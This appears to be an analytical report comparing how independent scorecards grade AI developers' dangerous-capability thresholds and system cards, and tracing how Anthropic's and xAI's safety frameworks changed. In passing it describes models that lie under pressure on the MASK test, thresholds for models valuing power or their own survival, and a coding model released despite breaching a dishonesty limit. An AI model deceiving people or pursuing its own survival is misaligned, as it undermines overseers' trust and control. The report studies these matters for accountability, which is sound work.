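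Three of the standard's creators then applied it to real system cards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) covers the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. The three researchers scored each benchmark separately, sent their scores and reasons to the companies' safety teams, and considered the teams' objections before finalising the scores. For lack of time, only one researcher made the initial assessment of the Gemini card, though all three discussed it afterwards.

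Of 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one card met 16 at least partly, and at least one card met eight in full. Each card on its own met far fewer. An imaginary card that combined the best reporting from all three would get

8 × 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 12 points out of 23, or 52%.

This is the same kind of calculation as SaferAI's peer ceiling. No card earned any credit on the other seven criteria. McCaslin and colleagues consider a card sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion, so all three fell well short, as would the imaginary card.

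Some omissions would be easy to fix, since a developer can often copy the number of questions or the scores of human experts from the paper that introduced the benchmark. Example questions are riskier to publish because they may contain dangerous information, though a developer can black out the name of a pathogen. A full account of elicitation might help attackers or competitors. STREAM does not penalise a company for withholding sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for them in the card.

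### What the three developers disclosed about thresholds

None of the three cards, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, contained falsification conditions. OpenAI had set "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are results suggesting that a model may have reached a capability threshold, but it used them internally. Anthropic published a cut-off for each benchmark but did not directly state how the combined results would raise or lower the model's risk level, so a reader who saw that a model had passed one test and failed another could not tell what the two results together meant.

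A published cut-off meets much of what 1(ii) requires, so Anthropic had less left to do on individual tests than OpenAI did. OpenAI already had the thresholds and mostly needed to publish them.

A developer might object that it weighs all the evidence together and that no formula would reproduce its judgement. Reed and colleagues accept that there can be good reasons for working this way and that it makes pre-registration harder. They ask only for an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than the developer expects. This would not bind the developer, which could revise its interpretation later. The request seems modest, since a team should be able to describe at least one combination of results that would worry it.

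A more serious difficulty is that a sound rule-out score may not exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes current tests as generally insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. A developer that agrees can still earn half credit on 1(ii) by saying that its test provides no strong evidence either way, and full credit by adding that the test contributes little to its safety assessment. It would then have to base its conclusion on other evidence, which another STREAM criterion requires it to describe.

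### One test: ProtocolQA in the o3 card

ProtocolQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, created by the research organisation FutureHouse. OpenAI rewrote the questions so that o3 had to answer in its own words, and said this made the test harder and more realistic. Reed and colleagues gave the result full or partial credit on 11 of the 20 applicable criteria. That could be worth from 5.5 points (28%) to 11 points (55%), depending on how many of the 11 were only partly met.

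OpenAI probably improved ProtocolQA by rewriting its questions, but STREAM requires developers who change someone else's benchmark to acknowledge and justify the change. If the change affects marking, the developer must also describe the qualifications of whoever altered the answer key. These details matter for thresholds because models can pick up clues from multiple-choice options, and their scores on the original and rewritten questions may correlate poorly. A cut-off chosen for the original ProtocolQA would therefore not carry over to OpenAI's version.

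The card also lacked an example question, which would have helped readers judge how hard the new version was. OpenAI didn't state what results would have falsified its conclusion about o3, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a higher ProtocolQA score would have changed it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes the same complaint about OpenAI's biology tests in general, while STREAM lets reviewers identify the specific information missing from a report.

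### What a company-wide grade misses

The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an evidence sheet for the July 2025 edition of the index, briefly describes the biological testing of Claude Opus 4. It lists ten evaluations and notes a high level of detail and numerical results with human and AI scores for comparison. This is to Anthropic's credit, but the number of tests does not show which ones had a justified cut-off or which ones the decision rested on. A company could improve its entry by adding another test that it did not intend to act on. Under STREAM, the company would have a further set of criteria to meet for that test.

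STREAM can also pick up thresholds that SaferAI's method would miss, because SaferAI's graders read only frameworks. This matters more than it did in 2025 because, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer specifies which chemical and biological evaluations would indicate that a model had passed a threshold. Anthropic leaves this to the system card. A rater who reads only the policy will find two thresholds described in words and no tests, whatever the system card contains.

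The same paper describes a one-sided use of tests at OpenAI. In its GPT-5.5 card, the company presented its biological tests as ruling out Critical, its highest capability level, but it had not said in any published evaluation what test result would meet the Critical threshold. Criterion 6(ii) addresses this omission by requiring developers to say what would have led to a *higher* determination.

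### A complete report of a bad test

McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM measures only reporting. A card can satisfy every criterion even if its tests are badly flawed, so nobody should use the marks to decide whether a model is safe. Suppose a developer sets its rule-out line at 95% on an easy quiz, explains that only a near-perfect score would match a leading virologist, and says that it chose the line beforehand. It would earn full credit on 1(ii), even though the justification is poor, because a model could help a novice long before it matched a leading virologist. STREAM leaves it to knowledgeable readers to notice such flaws, but ensures that they have the information to do so.

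Graders also look at one document at a time, so they don't have to search a company's website, but they can miss inconsistencies between cards. For example, a grader reading only the Claude 4 card would have had no reason to suspect that it included biology questions Anthropic had already abandoned. Stein-Perlman noticed this by comparing the card with an earlier one.

STREAM's first version covers only benchmarks, which Ho and Berg found made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The rest include trials with human volunteers and open-ended probing by experts, which are often closer to the real threat. The 125% threshold that Ho and Berg criticised came from a human trial, so STREAM's first version would not have covered it. McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary advice on reporting these trials, such as disclosing how the organisers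 recruited participants and whether the sample was large enough to support the conclusion, but they do not include it in the scoring.

This gap has probably widened. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialised expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, raises the company's dependence on human-intensive evaluations as an issue. Readers can learn less from a benchmark checklist about decisions that rely more on such evaluations.

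### Later reporting

McCaslin and colleagues called STREAM a first version and expected to revise it. Neither a second version nor a second round of scores seems to be public, so the only results cover three cards that are now more than a year old. Reed and colleagues warned that three cards from a few months of 2025 might not represent the industry, and had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

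*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a much larger reporting scheme, with automated records of 101,843 results from 5,816 models. It includes signals for how completely a developer has documented a result and whether readers can compare it with others. These would help readers spot a missing detail, but the scheme covers AI benchmarks in general, while STREAM's threshold criteria cover what a developer concludes from a dangerous capability test.

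Some reports on individual tests now include much of the detail STREAM calls for. SecureBio, where two of the standard's creators work, tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on 322 questions about practical virology. It reported a score of 52.0%, give or take 0.3 points, and no refusals. It also reported that the model outperformed every human expert who had taken the test, which readers could not tell from the 52% alone.

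## Which developers scored worst, and why the rankings differ

Reed and colleagues scored only three system cards, too few to rank companies. Of the three wider scorecards, which do rank them, DeepSeek is last in AI Lab Watch's, Cohere in SaferAI's and Mistral in the AI Safety Index. These three rankings cover sixteen companies in total, but only five companies appear in all of them.

The table shows each effort's overall results next to the parts of its rating most closely related to thresholds. A dash means the effort did not grade the company. Because the scales differ, comparing companies within a column makes more sense than comparing one company's scores across columns.

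| Company | AI Lab Watch, overall (July 2025) | AI Lab Watch, risk assessment (Sept 2025) | SaferAI, overall (April 2026) | SaferAI, risk analysis (April 2026) | Index, overall (June 2026) | Index, Risk Assessment (June 2026) | Index, Safety Frameworks (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% | 44% | 34% | 21% | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 17% | 34% | 33% | 28% | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
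| Google DeepMind | 21% | 29% | 20% | 21% | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | 5% | 6% | 21% | 27% | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 3% | 6% | 16% | 21% | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| Microsoft | 3% | 1% | 18% | 13% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 0% | – | – | F (0.47) | F | F |
| G42 | – | – | 24% | 18% | – | – | – |
| Amazon | – | – | 18% | 16% | – | – | – |
| NVIDIA | – | – | 16% | 11% | – | – | – |
| Magic | – | – | 11% | 14% | – | – | – |
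| Naver | – | – | 10% | 7% | – | – | – |
| Cohere | – | – | 8% | 5% | – | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | – | – | – | D- (0.88) | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | – | – | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| Mistral | – | – | – | – | F (0.33) | F | F |

The index stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. SaferAI's scores come from the April 2026 version of its paper, and the Future of Life Institute mentions a further update to SaferAI's ratings that July.

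### Who gets graded at all

SaferAI grades only companies that kept the promise they made in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Cohere came last among them. Stelling and colleagues name eight companies without a framework, including Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. If SaferAI had graded those eight too, they would presumably have scored 0% on every criterion, and Cohere would have come twelfth out of twenty.

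The Future of Life Institute chooses companies mainly by how capable their models are. For the 2026 edition, it consulted a public leaderboard, Arena, and looked for continued investment in frontier AI. It also wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral is the only European company in the index and may have been included because of that rule. DeepSeek had no model among the leaders at the time of selection, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research. Without Mistral and DeepSeek, xAI would be last.

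Each of the last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's scorecard added a company that ranked last. DeepSeek was last of seven in July 2025. Alibaba Cloud joined in December and came last of eight, and Mistral joined in the next edition and came last of nine. In December, the bottom five companies scored between 0.98 and 1.17, a range of 0.19, which is only slightly more than the 0.17 that one full letter grade in a single domain is worth.

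AI Lab Watch graded only one company without a safety framework, DeepSeek, and put it last.

The scorecards also differ in how much credit they give developers for having a framework. In the 2026 index, reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud some credit for having dedicated safety teams and signing general commitments, although one reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic". Both companies received a D- for Safety Frameworks, one step below xAI, which has published a framework. Under SaferAI's method, xAI would score 16 percentage points higher than either of them.

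### The five developers in all three rankings

Comparing only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI removes the effect of which companies each scorecard included. All three scorecards rank Anthropic first and xAI last. The index puts OpenAI second, DeepMind third and Meta fourth. AI Lab Watch swaps OpenAI and DeepMind, and SaferAI swaps DeepMind and Meta.

xAI's last place among the five is recent in the index. Both 2025 editions put it slightly above Meta. In 2026 Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, while xAI's fell from 1.17 to 0.65. xAI did not return the institute's survey, for the first time since the first edition, and its grades fell most in governance and information sharing. Going by the published letters, only about a fifth of xAI's fall came from the two domains that involve thresholds.

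### Why Anthropic and xAI tie on one measure

AI Lab Watch gave Anthropic 44% and xAI 6% for risk assessment, while SaferAI gave both companies 21% for risk analysis. SaferAI's score was 23 points lower for Anthropic but 15 points higher for xAI, so stricter grading alone does not explain the difference.

The two rankings differ because Stein-Perlman scored what companies did to find out whether their models were dangerous, while SaferAI scored what they had written in their frameworks. When Stein-Perlman reviewed companies' reports in spring 2025, Anthropic had published many test results and xAI had run no dangerous capability evaluations. Anthropic's results didn't count toward its SaferAI score, and xAI could get credit from SaferAI for written promises without testing a model.

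The tie also depends on SaferAI's weights. Risk tolerance counts for 35% of risk analysis, so Anthropic's 7% contributed about 2.5 of its 21 points, and xAI's 13% about 4.5. Anthropic made up the difference of about two points on thresholds and the rules attached to them. The two developers are far apart elsewhere in SaferAI's ratings. For risk treatment, Anthropic scored 41% and xAI scored 5%, partly because xAI said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" without describing them.

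The index grades tests and frameworks separately, so its grades can be used to check this explanation. If Anthropic's advantage lies mostly in its tests, it should lead xAI by more in Risk Assessment than in Safety Frameworks. In December 2025 it led by two letters in Risk Assessment (B against D) and one in Safety Frameworks (C+ against D+). The July 2025 grades show the same pattern. In 2026, however, the two leads were about equal, at 1.6 and 1.7 points on the index's scale. By then Anthropic had replaced its framework and received a higher grade, while xAI had kept its old one and received a lower grade. The 2025 editions are the fairer comparison because AI Lab Watch ended in September 2025 and SaferAI graded both companies' 2025 frameworks.

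Microsoft's results also fit the explanation. AI Lab Watch gave the company 1% for risk assessment, at a time when Stein-Perlman knew of no dangerous capability tests it had run. But SaferAI gave Microsoft's framework 18% overall, two percentage points more than xAI's.

### Why SaferAI put Meta above Google DeepMind

SaferAI scored Meta at 21% and DeepMind at 20%. But DeepMind led Meta by 16 points on AI Lab Watch and by 0.69 points, more than half a letter grade, on the index.

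Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, and note that the other ratings also consider safety research and system cards. They found Meta's framework more explicit about risk modeling and more detailed about monitoring models after release, while DeepMind's relied more on optional wording.

This explains much of AI Lab Watch's result. Risk assessment accounted for 7.6 points of DeepMind's 16-point lead, and safety research for 3.9. Meta, which had not shared its test results for Llama 4, scored 1% for risk assessment that July.

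It does not explain the index so well. The Safety Frameworks domain covers only frameworks and uses SaferAI's categories, yet in December 2025 the panel gave DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+. The reviewers did not overlook the strengths that SaferAI had found. In the 2026 edition they praised Meta's threat modeling, as well as DeepMind's use of RAND's security levels, which had also earned DeepMind high marks from SaferAI. But they considered Meta's framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks. The panel evidently weighed similar evidence differently. (Meta published a new framework in April 2026, and the gap narrowed to a C against a C-.)

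Optional wording cannot have caused the reversal by itself either. SaferAI already rated Meta above DeepMind in July 2025, by 22% to 20%, before DeepMind's September revision introduced the phrase that Stelling and colleagues quote as their example. They also credit Meta's plans for monitoring, but monitoring belongs to risk treatment, where DeepMind outscored Meta by 27% to 20%.

Meta's one-point lead comes down to a single criterion. For describing its risk tolerance in words, Meta got 75% and DeepMind got 10%. The criterion is worth 2.3 points overall, so the difference between their marks is worth

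0.65 × 2.3 = 1.5 points.

DeepMind would have finished ahead of Meta in SaferAI's ranking if it had described the harms it wants to prevent as clearly as Meta did. SaferAI's results therefore show that the two frameworks are roughly equal in quality. The other ratings disagree with that finding much more than they disagree with the order of the two companies.

### How independent are the ratings?

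Agreement among the three ratings is weaker evidence because the Future of Life Institute borrowed from the other two. It took its four Safety Frameworks indicators from SaferAI and used AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research for one of its four Existential Safety indicators, adding newer research and companies that the list had not covered.

That makes 5 of the index's 37 indicators. If reviewers gave equal weight to every indicator within a domain, the borrowed material would account for

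1/6 + (1/4 × 1/6) = 5/24, or about 21% of the overall score.

The index's ranking hardly depends on this material. Leaving out both domains and averaging the other four, with an F counted as zero, gives the same order except that Alibaba Cloud moves just ahead of Z.ai, which had led it by only 0.01.

SaferAI may have had more influence on the grades for frameworks in July 2025, when the institute gave reviewers sheets with SaferAI's percentage marks. The panel gave DeepMind, Meta and xAI each a D+, and SaferAI's overall scores for them that month were also close, at 20%, 22% and 18%. By December DeepMind had revised its framework. SaferAI thought the revision had weakened several commitments, but the panel raised DeepMind to a C+ and left the other two at D+. The panel was clearly willing to disagree with SaferAI by then, but in July the reviewers may simply have followed the marks they were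 shown.

All three efforts also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a developer may score low on all three only because it discloses little.

SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest over G42, whose framework it helped to write. G42 came third of the twelve companies. It got 90% for its risk committee, its commitment to external audits and its description in words of how secure its models must be. These marks may well be fair, since a company that takes advice from the people who wrote the criteria should find it easier to meet them. SaferAI discloses its involvement, but neither of the other efforts graded G42, so there is no outside score to compare with SaferAI's.

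### Which results hold under every method

Anthropic's first place overall is the most stable result. Its index score was 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66 in the last three editions, and it also ranked first in the other two efforts, although SaferAI scored it only one point above OpenAI. Its lead is less secure in the categories most closely related to thresholds. OpenAI scored higher on SaferAI's risk analysis, and the two companies received the same letter grade for Risk Assessment in the 2026 index.

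In the 2026 index, the four companies without safety frameworks (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) received lower grades in both Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks than any of the five companies with them. AI Lab Watch gave DeepSeek 0% for risk assessment. The index's overall scores obscure the gap between the two groups, because much better grades for Current Harms helped Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud finish above xAI, which has a framework. It is unclear which of the four is worst on thresholds, because the published letter grades show DeepSeek and Mistral failing both domains.

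Among the five developers that all three scorecards graded, xAI scored lowest or tied for lowest on the part of each scorecard most closely related to thresholds. It tied with Meta in AI Lab Watch and with Anthropic and DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings, and it alone scored lowest in the index.

Several other results each depend on a single rubric. Only SaferAI ranks Meta above DeepMind or rates Anthropic and xAI equally. Only AI Lab Watch ranks DeepMind above OpenAI, and that result does not come from risk assessment.

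## How Anthropic and xAI changed their thresholds while being graded

Anthropic and xAI, the first and last of the five developers that all three scorecards graded, rewrote their thresholds several times during the grading. Both companies' final thresholds contained fewer numbers than their original ones.

### Anthropic's revision of October 2024

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, consisted of what Anthropic calls "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, the company had to have matching safeguards ready. One threshold, for a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, was numerical. A model would reach it by succeeding at half of the tasks on a list.

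Version 2.0 replaced this policy on October 15, 2024, and had no such pass mark. Its new threshold for AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the approach as "more flexible and nuanced". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the central promise, still presenting the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards.

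Soon after publishing its first ratings, SaferAI lowered Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5. It objected that Anthropic had replaced precisely defined thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions that outsiders would find harder to check.

In the discussion under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a critic complained that employees would now design and run tests on the fly, and that the chief executive, who had every incentive to release the model, would make the final decision. Another commenter replied that the old policy hadn't fully specified any test either, and hadn't suggested that Anthropic would design its tests before training a model. As this commenter read the new policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would approve or reject a report arguing that a model had not crossed a threshold.

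The reply is a fair correction, and it makes SaferAI's cut look a little harsh. A pass mark of 50% means little if the company can still choose the details of the tasks. The new process also sensibly put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to argue that a model was safe enough. But such an argument needs a stated result that would defeat it, and version 2.0 left the people writing the report to decide what that result was. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic said it preferred the flexibility of such arguments to tests approved in advance by its board.

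Anthropic acknowledged being "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", but it kept a list, more specific than its published thresholds, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It shared the list only with selected organisations, such as the Frontier Model Forum. Secrecy is easier to justify here than for most thresholds, because a list of the abilities that matter most for building a weapon could help someone build one.

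### A security requirement dropped days before it applied

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated May 14, 2025, changed safeguards rather than capabilities. TIME reported that Anthropic removed commitments to tackle insider threats (employees who might steal a model's weights) days before releasing the Claude 4 models, the first that would have had to meet them. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, called the change "very bad process".

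SaferAI gave the change as one reason Anthropic's score fell between SaferAI's first ratings and July 2025. But SaferAI had also changed its rating method by then, so the drop is poor evidence of how much version 2.2 weakened the policy.

The timing of the change is more informative than the score. Anthropic revised the requirement just before it took effect, and so avoided both a delay and a broken promise. It may have had good reasons to think the old requirement was too strict, since a company can hardly run a model without giving some staff access to it, but it could have found this out at any time in the preceding months.

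### Version 3 and the end of the unilateral pause

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that under the old policy Anthropic was supposed to pause development if the required safeguards weren't ready.

In Version 3.0 (February 24, 2026), Anthropic kept capability thresholds, mostly in words, but dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Whether it will hold back now depends partly on what its competitors do, which the policy covers in a separate appendix. The introduction to the 2024 policy made a commitment *not* to do something, whereas the introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks" that should help ensure "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". A company weighing benefits against costs can respond to a worrying test result by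 pointing to larger benefits, which the old rule did not allow, at least on paper.

Anthropic gave several reasons, including that it had difficulty telling whether a model had crossed a threshold, particularly in biology, and that a pause by one company achieves little if the others carry on. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports, External Review*, the recommendations are for measures that need governments, or several parties acting together.

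These reasons support different changes. Difficulty measuring capabilities is a reason to rewrite the thresholds, or to say what the company will do when the evidence is unclear. It is a weak reason to drop the pause, which could have applied to unclear cases as well. The argument about competitors would justify dropping the pause even if Anthropic could measure every capability perfectly, but it gives no reason to make a threshold vague.

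Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, published a personal defence of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Stelling and colleagues cite his further argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If finding that a model is over the threshold would stop a company's main product, the staff who assess the model are under great pressure not to reach that finding, and they might assess it more honestly if the consequence were less severe.

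The best argument for version 3 is probably that staff may be more willing to say a model has crossed a threshold when saying so has fewer consequences. But outsiders then have less to hold the company to.

Stelling and colleagues scored only version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, but they commended Anthropic for explaining the change at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done for their own changes. The AI Safety Index raised Anthropic's grade for its framework, although one reviewer thought the retreat had damaged frameworks everywhere. Press coverage was more critical, with headlines such as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

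Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8, 2026, after only three revisions in the twenty months from the first version to version 2.2. Anyone checking whether a model stayed within the thresholds now has to find out which thresholds were in force that month.

### xAI's draft: eleven example numbers

xAI had no framework when SaferAI published its first ratings, and it scored 0%. The draft that xAI (2025) dated February 20 contained more numbers than any version of Anthropic's policy. For the risk that people would misuse its models, xAI listed six tests, with a possible threshold for each and a score for comparison.

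| Test | Example threshold | Score given for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 35.4% (best models), 22.1% (expert virologists) |
| WMDP-Bio, on hazardous biology | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) |
| ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 50% | 79% (human experts) |
| BioLP-bench, on laboratory protocols | 20% | 38.4% (average expert) |
| Cybench, on hacking challenges | 30% | 35% (leading model) |
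| WMDP-Cyber, on hazardous cybersecurity | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) |

Five more numbers covered loss of control, when people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. One was a limit of 50% on how often a model lies on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The other four concerned whether a model values things like power and its own survival.

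The thresholds in xAI's draft were weaker commitments than they look. The draft gave each one as "X%", with a number only as an example, and xAI said it would choose the real numbers in a later version. xAI also said the framework would apply only to future models that were not yet in development.

The table also shows that existing models were already over the example threshold on all four tests for which xAI gave a model's score. If the thresholds were limits on ability, any competitive new model would have exceeded them immediately. They make more sense as limits on what a model will do *after* xAI has added safeguards, since a model that refuses to answer a test's questions about dangerous viruses gets a low score. The draft supports this reading, because it said that safeguards were "adequate only if" the model's performance was "within stated thresholds". In SaferAI's terms, the thresholds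 would then have been closer to key control indicators than to key risk indicators, even though they came from capability tests.

### What was left in August 2025

xAI had promised an updated version within three months and took six. In the meantime it released Grok 4. The final framework, which xAI (2025) dated August 20, contained none of the six misuse thresholds. Stein-Perlman, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), called their removal the biggest difference between the two documents, and noted that xAI had never put the draft into practice.

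xAI kept only one of the eleven example numbers, the limit on MASK, and made a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" a condition of releasing a model. It added one new condition, the limit of 1 in 20 on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions. It also replaced the sentence about adequate safeguards with a statement that the need for some safeguards "may depend on how a model performs on relevant benchmarks".

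For biology and chemistry, the exchange was arguably reasonable, because a company that assumes its models are dangerous and filters all of them has less need for a score to determine when to start filtering. xAI now listed the steps in making a weapon that it wanted to block, such as obtaining restricted supplies or altering a pathogen, and described filters for detecting them. Stelling and colleagues considered this the best published risk model in any framework.

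For cybersecurity, by contrast, xAI relied on its models' basic training to refuse criminal requests. It justified this by saying that outside testers had found the models less capable than a human professional. A claim that a model lacks an ability is the kind that most needs a rule-out criterion, but xAI had just deleted its two cybersecurity thresholds.

Stelling and colleagues remark that Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft, so the deleted numbers would have mattered immediately. This doesn't show that xAI broke a promise, because the numbers were examples in a draft that xAI never adopted, and the draft might not have covered Grok 4. The draft also never said whether to use scores obtained with the model's safeguards on or off, which a final version could have settled in a sentence. If xAI meant the thresholds for a model with safeguards on, a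 high score obtained with them off would not have counted against Grok 4.

### The limits that xAI kept, and then dropped

xAI soon ran into one of its two remaining numbers. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, a September 2025 article for The Information, reported that the company had released Grok Code Fast 1 in violation of the framework almost as soon as it had published it. AI Lab Watch had spotted the violation in xAI's own documents. The model was too dishonest on MASK.

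xAI's criterion applied to every release, whatever the model was for. For that reason, Stein-Perlman rejected the possible defence that a coding model has little opportunity to deceive anyone about the facts in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. He also noted that xAI hadn't said whether it met the other limit, on restricted questions. Stein-Perlman had discovered the clearest violation of a threshold by any of the graded companies, but he thought both of xAI's thresholds were nearly meaningless and that meeting them would be little evidence of safety.

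In December 2025, xAI (2025) published another version to comply with California's new law. It kept both limits word for word, including the one that Grok Code Fast 1 had broken, and added no exception for coding models. The main numerical change was to the harm xAI particularly wanted to prevent, which earlier versions had described as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The new version adopted the law's definition, which lowers the first figure to 50 and counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

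xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) reported that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even when testers tried to get around its safeguards. The testers used a set of single-message templates, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would respond to a patient attacker who tries different approaches over a long conversation. xAI also gave outside evaluators an early version of the model to test, mainly for catastrophic risks.

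xAI's framework of June 30, 2026 has neither limit. xAI (2026) no longer names the tests it will use, and it promises to consult "risk tiers" and "appropriate safety margins" without defining either. It still refers to deciding whether a model has reached a threshold but doesn't give one. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

The document is better in other ways. xAI promises to do a full risk assessment at least once a year, to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, and to go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The document also now covers large-scale manipulation. Some of these promises might score higher on SaferAI's criteria than the deleted numbers did.

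In its strangest passage, on cyberattacks, xAI states that frontier models can already provide "meaningful uplift" in finding targets, developing exploits and running attacks. Other developers use much the same phrase to define the threshold at which stronger safeguards become necessary. xAI responds with training, filters and monitoring, but does not say how well any of them must work.

The framework appeared too late for both the April 2026 version of SaferAI's paper and the 2026 index.

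### Why xAI's risk tolerance score fell from 57% to 13%

SaferAI's marks for xAI changed a great deal between July 2025 and April 2026, most of all for risk tolerance, which fell from 57% to 13%. The July mark, given when only xAI's draft framework existed, was more than twice that of any of the other four leading developers. The two texts don't show that the August framework removed most of what the draft said about risk tolerance.

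xAI got nothing in either round for its process of setting a tolerance, so the whole fall comes from the three criteria for defining one. Each point lost on one of them lowers the score by 0.8 ÷ 3, or about 0.27.

| Criterion | July 2025 | April 2026 | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance described in words | 90% | 50% | −10.7 |
| Tolerance with a probability attached | 75% | 0% | −20.0 |
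| Tolerance as probability times severity | 50% | 0% | −13.3 |
| **Risk tolerance** | **57%** | **13%** | **−44.0** |

The passage SaferAI quotes as xAI's risk tolerance, about a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, is nearly identical in the February draft and the August framework. Both refer to a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of such an event, but neither gives a probability for "non-trivial".

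The criteria did change, from covering "most" risks to covering "all" of them. Stelling and colleagues fault xAI for not setting a risk tolerance for loss of control, so the stricter wording could explain the first row, or about 11 of the 44 points. It may explain less than that, because Meta lost only 15 percentage points on this criterion after the same change, and OpenAI and Anthropic lost none, whereas xAI lost 40.

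It cannot explain the other two rows. If xAI had stated a probability for most risks, requiring one for every risk would have lowered its marks, but a mark of zero means the subject isn't mentioned. The graders must have changed their minds about whether xAI had stated a probability at all. At least 33 of the 44 points, or three-quarters of the fall, therefore look like rescoring. The April marks are more accurate, and xAI's 57% was too high from the beginning.

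xAI's own changes probably account for little or none of the fall. The July graders may have counted the test scores in the draft's deleted thresholds as a kind of quantified tolerance. But the August framework still had two numerical limits, which xAI called "risk acceptance criteria", and they earned nothing in April on either of the criteria that call for numbers. Stelling and colleagues also list the marks that xAI's revision lowered, and risk tolerance is not among them, though this is only weak support because the list leaves out the deleted thresholds too.

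Its mark for numerical key risk indicator (KRI) thresholds fell as well, from 75% to 10%, and here the text did change. Some of this is probably rescoring too, since Anthropic's mark on the same criterion dropped from 50% to 25% with no revision of its policy in between. At most, the deletion cost xAI

0.65 × 2.2 = 1.4 points out of 100,

compared with about 3.9 points for the passage on deaths and damage that it had left alone.

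SaferAI raised its mark for xAI's policy on halting development from 10% to 50%, even though xAI had weakened the policy's wording. In February, xAI wrote that it "would temporarily fully shut down" a system that made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely. In August, xAI changed "would" to "may". These scores are no guide to whether xAI's framework was getting better or worse, and comparing the documents is a better way to find out.

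### Why a precise threshold is a bad bargain for the company that sets it

In July 2025, xAI scored 75% for numerical KRI thresholds, the highest mark among the five leading developers and worth about 1.6 points out of 100. xAI earned this mark with example numbers it had not adopted, for models it had not begun to develop.

xAI did adopt one numeric threshold, and within weeks a news story reported that it had broken its own policy. California can now fine companies for such violations. A reporter could not write the same story under the June 2026 framework, because if another coding model lied on most of the MASK questions, xAI could say it had considered the result along with everything else, and no outsider could show otherwise.

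A vague threshold does not stop a careful company from acting. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards without having established that the model needed them. But when a company with a vague threshold does nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the model is safely below the threshold or the company has decided not to look too closely. A clear promise can embarrass a company even when the company doesn't break it. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause openly, with a long explanation, and got worse headlines than it would have for a promise that nobody had understood.

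Companies can resist this incentive. xAI kept the MASK limit for at least three months after The Information reported the violation, though it could easily have narrowed or removed the limit. But the rubrics do little to counter the incentive. SaferAI grades each framework as it stands, so a company that deletes a threshold loses the points it had gained and scores the same as a company that never set one.

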